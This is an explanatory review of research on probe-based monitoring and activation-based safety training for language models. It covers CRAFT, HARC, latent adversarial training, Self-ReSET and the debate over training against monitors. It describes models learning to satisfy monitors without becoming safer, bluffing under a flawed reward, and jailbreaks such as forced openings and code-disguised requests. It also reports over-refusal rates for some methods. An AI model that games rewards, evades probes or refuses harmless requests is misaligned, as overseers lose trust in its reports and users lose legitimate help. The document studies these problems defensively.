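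Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months, rather than on a full account of how networks compute. The full account has proved difficult, and turning activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

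In most of the cases above, the model's actions or written reasoning helped people judge whether an explanation was right. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read activations will be more necessary but also harder to check, because there will be less text to compare them with.

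## Training that targets internal states

Developers could use internal readings to train a model as well as to monitor it. If a leftover signal reflects a disposition to act unsafely, training that removes the signal might also remove the disposition. But removing the signal could weaken what makes the model refuse if it reflects recognition of danger. Researchers have tried to weaken such signals, to strengthen them, and to make behaviour safer without scoring them.

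### From an activation to a training signal

Safety training usually judges only the text that a model writes. To judge activations as well, researchers can add a score to the loss, which is the number that training tries to make smaller. Suppose a fixed harm direction v gives an activation h the score v · h. The activation depends on the model's weights, so

effect of a weight on the score = v · (effect of that weight on h)

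Training calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts that weight in the direction that lowers the score. The score can therefore fall even if the model keeps writing the same text.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each answer then gets an advantage:

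advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of other answers less likely. A probe can supply the reward, but training does not calculate how each weight affects the probe's output, so the model can learn to get a high reward from the probe only through answers it wrote that scored well. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses simple probes in this way to train a student model to make factually correct claims.

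Circuit breakers, an earlier method introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2024, use a training loss to push the model's activations for harmful inputs towards directions perpendicular to the original model's activations. The method acts only on text that the model already represents much like the harmful training examples, which may be why it missed many escalating conversations.

### Three regions and three rewards

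Reasoning models sometimes write harmful material in their reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this superficial safety alignment and presents CRAFT, a training method meant to prevent it.

CRAFT first divides the model's internal states into regions. The model labelled reasoning written in response to harmful prompts as safe, unsafe or "rethink" (not clearly harmful but in need of another look), and the safety classifier Llama Guard checked the labels. A small network turns the activation at the last token of the reasoning into a shorter vector, z. Training gives each class its own centre and keeps z similar when the reasoning is paraphrased or loses words. A scorer then converts z into a safety score p_z, with targets of 0 for unsafe, 0.5 for rethink and 1 for safe.

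In the second stage, GRPO trains the model with a weighted sum of three rewards:

latent reward = α cos(z, safe centre) − β cos(z, unsafe centre) + γ cos(z, rethink centre)

text reward = 2 P(S|y) − 1

consistency reward = 1 − |p_z − P(S|y)|

Here P(S|y) is an outside evaluator's estimate of the probability that the final answer y is safe. The table applies the last two formulas to invented scores.

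| Case | p_z | P(S\|y) | Text reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after reasoning that scores as unsafe | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Refusal after reasoning that scores as safe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Harmful answer after reasoning that scores as unsafe | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

The two refusals get the same text reward, so training on answers alone would not favor either one. The harmful answer gets the full consistency reward because its text matches the internal reading, so that reward makes sense only when combined with the other two.

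The latent reward is also higher near the rethink centre. In the original activations of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the models trained with CRAFT, this centre lies 83% of the way from the safe centre to the unsafe one, measured along the line between them. It is also further from each of them than they are from each other, so rethink reasoning must differ from safe and unsafe reasoning in ways that have little to do with safety.

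### How much the activations add

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model on 2,500 harmful prompts and some harmless ones. They report that harmfulness scores fell by an average of 82.1% for reasoning and 89.6% for final answers. Averaged over both models and two collections of jailbreak prompts, the score fell from about 0.65 to 0.12 for reasoning and from about 0.44 to 0.04 for answers. Scores on maths and coding tests rose by an average of 8.0%.

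Most of this improvement is possible without using activations. IPO, the strongest alternative tested, replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safety reminders and trains the model to prefer the corrected text. It reduced the same two averages to about 0.14 and 0.07, so CRAFT's advantage over text-based training is much smaller than its advantage over the original models.

Removing individual rewards from CRAFT suggests that the activations play a larger role than the text. Training with all the rewards reduced Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.524 to 0.099. The score after training was 0.371 without the consistency reward, 0.353 without the latent reward, and 0.279 without the text reward. With the text reward alone, it only fell to 0.423. However, other researchers have achieved far larger gains by rewarding only the final answer, so the text-only result probably doesn't show the limit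 of training on text.

Luo and colleagues used the same scoring tool to supply the text reward and to judge the final answers, which could favour CRAFT. They repeated one of the tests with Llama Guard and got similar rankings, but they had also used Llama Guard to check the labels behind the three regions, so it was not fully independent. They did not test attacks designed to defeat CRAFT's internal scorer.

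### A proof that allows the text to stay the same

Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that training with the consistency reward can't converge to a model that refuses while its internal reading stays unsafe. They assume that training reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the model would increase the reward, and that the text evaluator stays fixed. They also assume that p_z changes smoothly with the activations, and that a small change to the model can always move the final activation slightly without changing the probability of any output.

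Suppose a model refuses with P(S|y) = 0.95 and p_z = 0.30. By the last assumption, a nearby model writes exactly the same text but has a slightly higher p_z. It earns the same text reward and a higher consistency reward, so the first model was not at a local optimum. The argument applies until the gap is small:

average of |p_z − P(S|y)| ≤ C × ε

where ε is the size of the permitted movement and C depends on how sharply the scorer reacts to it.

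The assumption guarantees only that some small movement exists. The proof needs a movement in the right direction, whose gain in consistency at least offsets any loss in latent reward. More seriously, the proof shows that the reading of the model's internal state will come to agree with the text, but not that the model becomes safer. The model with the higher reward writes the same text with the same probabilities, and only the reading has improved. A model could learn to satisfy a monitor in this way.

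### Harm recognition as a trigger for refusal

HARC treats the harm signal as something to preserve. Because that signal often returns while a jailbroken model writes its answer, Chua and colleagues measured both directions in the answer as well, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens:

harm direction in answers = mean over harmful answers − mean over harmless answers

refusal direction in answers = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

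Researchers removed the refusal direction from a model that normally refuses in order to get harmful answers from it. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction from prompts was similar to the one from answers, and the two refusal directions were also similar to each other.

For a harmful prompt, HARC adds this loss:

L = max(0, m − cos(h₁, harm direction)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, refusal direction))

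The activation h₁ comes from the last token of the user's instruction, h₂ comes from the last token of the whole prompt, and m is a target. For a harmful prompt, the loss is the total amount by which the two cosines fall short of m. If m is 0.5 and the harm and refusal cosines are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so only a stronger refusal signal can reduce it. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises either cosine if it is above zero. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of answers. Other terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its original word probabilities on harmless ones.

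Chua and colleagues call this coupling, but the formula only makes both signals strong on the harmful training prompts and doesn't make one depend on the other. The attack results are better evidence of a link. After training, role-play attacks and reworded requests raised both signals, whereas in the original Llama model each of these attacks left one of them weak.

The table gives the average success rate across four attacks and, after the slash, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused. RepBend is another method that reshapes activations.

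| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 10.9% | 63.2% / 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals and harmless chat | 15.7% / 23.9% | 25.7% / 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% / 11.3% | 50.9% / 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% / 87.8% | 1.9% / 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% | 13.3% / 2.6% |

RepBend shows why jailbreak resistance and wrongful refusals both need to be measured, since a model that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks but also refuses harmless prompts. HARC did better on both measures than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. But the ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts, so some of HARC's advantage, especially in wrongful refusals, may come from that term and not from the directions.

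HARC helped least against requests disguised as coding tasks, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these requests are initially nearly perpendicular to both directions and so give the loss little to amplify. That doesn't follow from the formula, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the loss acts only on training prompts, few of which may have been disguised as code. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced this attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' rates to below 1%.

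The protection is also easy to remove for someone who can change the weights, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed it. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is a drawback of changing so little of the network.

### A refusal that depends on seeing danger

If a model refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful, HARC would leave that harm signal in place and strengthen the refusal it causes. The signal remaining after a refusal might then stay the same or grow. A monitor that treated every such signal as a fault would raise more alarms even though the model had become safer.

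CRAFT's effect depends on what its scorer has learned. All three regions come from reasoning about harmful prompts, so reasoning that identifies the danger and declines should count as safe. Moving towards the safe region would then not require the model to stop recognising harm, and might strengthen that recognition. But the scorer could also have learned to respond to harmful wording, even when the reasoning condemns it.

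An example from the paper shows how close these two possibilities are. A user asks for an anonymous letter attacking a colleague's biracial marriage. Before CRAFT training, the model repeats the insult in its reasoning and calls it deeply harmful. Luo and colleagues describe this as superficial alignment because harmful expressions appear before the refusal. After training, the model still calls such language racist and harmful in its reasoning, but it avoids the insult and discusses the value of diverse societies. Karne's experiments suggest that milder wording can itself lower a harm signal, so the activations may look safer partly because the model describes the danger more politely.

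If p_z does respond to the model's recognition that a request is harmful, the consistency reward would discourage that recognition, because once a refusal is safe, the model can increase its reward only by raising p_z. The model could learn to refuse familiar requests without first representing them as harmful. Ordinary refusal tests would not reveal this change, but the model might then comply with a follow-up that is dangerous only because of the earlier request.

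To test whether CRAFT training makes refusal depend less on recognizing harm, researchers could project activations onto one fixed harmfulness direction before and after training, then weaken that direction in both versions of the model. If weakening the direction reduced refusals much less after training, the answer would be yes. Luo and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction. Neither paper tests whether its method removes traces of earlier harmful training.

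### A method that aims to preserve intent

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, aimed to make a model keep representing a request as harmful throughout its answer. They trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using Llama-2-7B-chat's internal states at the end of 200 requests. The probe was more than 98% accurate at that point, but little better than guessing after a forced opening such as "Sure, here is". They conclude that the model no longer recognizes the harmful intent after such an opening.

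The probe might instead have stopped working at the new positions. It used the final layer, where activations mostly reflect the next word, and it was trained only on the ends of requests. The J-Anchor experiments compared forced openings with harmless conversations on a newer Llama model. There, the harm signal stayed well above its baseline even in answers that were harmful.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small network to give the same vector to different versions of a harmful request, such as the plain request, the request with an agreeing opening, and the request with part of a harmful answer. They froze this network and used it in reinforcement learning. The model had to continue from risky openings, and each token of its continuation received a penalty:

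penalty = max(0, cos(vector for the current state, vector for the original request) − 0.2)

A harmful 40-token answer with a cosine of 0.7 would receive a penalty of 20. If the model switched to a refusal after four tokens and the cosine fell below 0.2, the total penalty would be 2. A second reward for general quality keeps the model from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

This penalty conflicts with the stated aim. Zhou and colleagues want the state to retain the harmful intent whether the model refuses or complies. But a refusal whose states still resembled the original request would continue to be penalised, so the reward favours refusals that lose the signal. The method may therefore teach the model to abandon harmful text effectively but do little to preserve its recognition of harm.

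The training cut the success rate of forced openings from 51% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, a rival method in which the model checks its own answer as it writes had already cut these rates to 0.3% and 1.9%. An attack that hides requests in code still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues found little change in scores for maths, coding and truthfulness, but those scores don't show how often the trained models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

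### Refusal under disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations during training but still judges its text. In each round, an inner step looks for a disturbance ε that makes the model behave harmfully, and adds it to the activations of an early or middle layer:

h′ = h + λ × ε / ‖ε‖

λ sets the strength of the disturbance. An outer step then adjusts the model's weights so that the model refuses harmful requests despite the disturbance, while its answers to harmless requests stay close to the original ones. This addresses the weakness of the dissociated models, which refused in ordinary use but complied after a small internal change.

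Versions from 2024 onwards used a disturbance chosen to make one particular harmful answer likely. Others removed the refusal direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that such disturbances expose the model to too few kinds of failure. Their method searches for many disturbances at once. It favours those that shift a later layer strongly, shift it similarly across different harmful requests, and differ from one another in their effects. Some of the disturbances it found led to role-play, and others led to code or answers in other languages.

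The average harmfulness score over seven attacks fell from 29 to 4 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 16 to 4 in Llama-3-8B and from 51 to 5 in Mistral-7B. The older version that aimed at one harmful answer lowered the scores to 10, 7 and 13, respectively. The models also refused harmless requests that sound risky more often, with the rate roughly doubling in Qwen and Llama, to 12% and 20%, and rising from 1% to 4% in Mistral. In a controlled comparison on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number.

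The outer step of latent adversarial training rewards the model for refusing under the disturbance, however strongly or weakly it represents danger. This training therefore works less directly against a monitor than a method that rewards a low harm score does, but it may still change the activations enough to make a probe trained beforehand inaccurate.

### Recovery learned from text alone

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to turn back from their own unsafe reasoning. It does not use activations. During training, a guard model reads the reasoning text and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software cuts the reasoning at that point and stores the beginning. The model later continues from this stored passage and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe. For a harmless request, it receives 1 only if it answers safely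 without refusing.

The store holds 256 passages and discards the oldest first, so the model practises on its recent mistakes. The researchers tested the result by making models continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths. The table shows the share of safe answers after the first 50 tokens of this reasoning and after all of it.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
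|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% / 8.4% | 17.9% / 13.0% | 7.5% / 2.8% |
| Same reward, no stored passages | 31.3% / 11.5% | 52.8% / 22.0% | 56.6% / 40.6% |
| Fixed unsafe passages (RECAP) | 38.9% / 14.5% | 72.4% / 40.7% | 60.4% / 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8% / 39.7% | 82.1% / 63.4% | 87.7% / 81.1% |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of reward, so the large difference between them must come mainly from practice on the stored passages. The tests are fairly small, with about 100 to 130 cases per model, judging by the percentages. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own version of RECAP because its code was not public.

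Recovery is much harder when the reasoning disguises the harm. On a set of such passages, Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers from 0% to 23.5% in the distilled Qwen model and to 37% in the distilled Llama model. The other methods reached at most 3% and 10.5%, respectively. On ordinary harmless requests, the trained models complied about as often as before, and their maths scores hardly changed.

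The guard that selects the passages makes many mistakes. In a check of 2,935 shortened pieces of reasoning, 94% of those it flagged were unsafe, but that share is high largely because most of the sample was unsafe. Judging by the figures, the guard missed about a third of the unsafe pieces and flagged roughly 30% of the safe ones. Self-ReSET worked anyway, probably because a wrongly selected passage only gives the model another starting point, and the reward depends on the final answer.

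These results show that a model can learn to recover without any reward for its internal state. They also suggest that such a reward could do harm, because a model has to represent its reasoning as unsafe before it can turn back, and penalizing every unsafe reading could discourage that step. Zhang and colleagues did not measure activations, so their results don't show whether the recovered models returned to internal states like those of a clean conversation.

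### Training against the monitor

The main objection to training on internal signals is that training against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable without making behaviour safer. Developers who train only on answers can still check the written reasoning and the activations for signs of a hidden problem. If they also train on the activations, the activations may look safe only because the model has learned to make them look safe. Anthropic avoided using internal features as a training signal for this reason.

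Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that this could happen but argues for studying when it does. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, he points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers accept this when they train on a model's answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether training on its activations is different.

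Training on outputs can go wrong in a similar way. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models to judge whether programs contained bugs, using a flawed reward. Given a buggy program, a model could bluff by calling it correct, for a guaranteed reward b, or honestly call it buggy, for a reward r with probability p, the chance that its evidence would convince a checker. If p is 0.7, r is 1 and b is 0.8, honesty earns 0.7 on average and bluffing earns 0.8. When the average reward for honesty was 5% lower than the reward for bluffing, two models almost stopped reporting bugs, with at most 3% honest verdicts left. When it was twice as high, they remained honest. When it was three times as high, they also began to call many correct programs buggy, much as safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests.

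This example addresses only part of the objection, because someone could still examine those models' activations for signs of bluffing. The usual reply is to keep some detectors out of training. A developer who trains against one probe might still be able to use a new probe, a nonlinear probe, or a tool that turns activations into text. Critics respond that these detectors may all rely on the same information, so training against one could also weaken the others.

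How the probe is used in training probably matters too. Nanda is less worried about a probe that stays frozen, because a new one can probably recover the signal afterwards. If developers refit the probe every hundred steps or so, the model is trained against each new version, which could make it unreadable to any linear probe. Nanda also expects a probe to be harder to break when it only supplies a reward and training can't use gradients through it. One critic suspects instead that a reward may teach the model a general way to keep its internal states from triggering probes, while a direct loss may teach it to evade only the probe used in training.

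There is little evidence on these questions. One commenter on Nanda's post points out that developers have trained language models with reward models, whose last step works much like a linear probe, without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so the model in training can change the activations that this probe reads only by writing different text. Luo and colleagues report that safe and unsafe reasoning became easier to tell apart in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model after CRAFT training, but they judged this from a two-dimensional plot of the activations that the training had shaped. A result from one small model also doesn't show what would happen to a probe for deception in a much more capable one.

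HARC recalculates its directions every 200 steps, blending 30% of the new version with 70% of the old, which resembles the practice that worries Nanda. But it rewards a strong harm signal on harmful prompts, so training doesn't favor hiding the signal there. The signal could still come to track the style of the training prompts, and a monitor based on it would then miss harmful requests in other styles. Researchers could detect this by fitting probes to different kinds of harmful requests after training.

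Whether training against a probe works also depends on the goal of the training. The probe has to withstand the full pressure of training if the model can do well on the task only by breaking it, but if another solution works equally well, the probe only has to make the bad solution score worse than that one. Nanda is therefore more optimistic about using internal signals to keep a model trained on narrow bad data from becoming broadly misaligned, and reports that an earlier experiment of this kind worked somewhat.

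*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with critics that the simplest version of this training is a bad idea for language models. It still favours research on the approach because human brains seem to do something similar. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so a belief inside the brain must be able to trigger its reward system.

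The critics also worry about incentives. One expects companies to adopt any method that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, and thinks companies should instead have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that outside researchers could test whether a method hides problems fairly easily, and that adding internal signals to the training of the largest models would be enough trouble to delay adoption. Another commenter estimates that the necessary changes would take a few days.

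Activations could also guide training without becoming part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an activation probe could replace the text guard in Self-ReSET and select the points from which the model is trained to recover. Evading the probe would do little to increase the reward, which would still depend only on the final answer.
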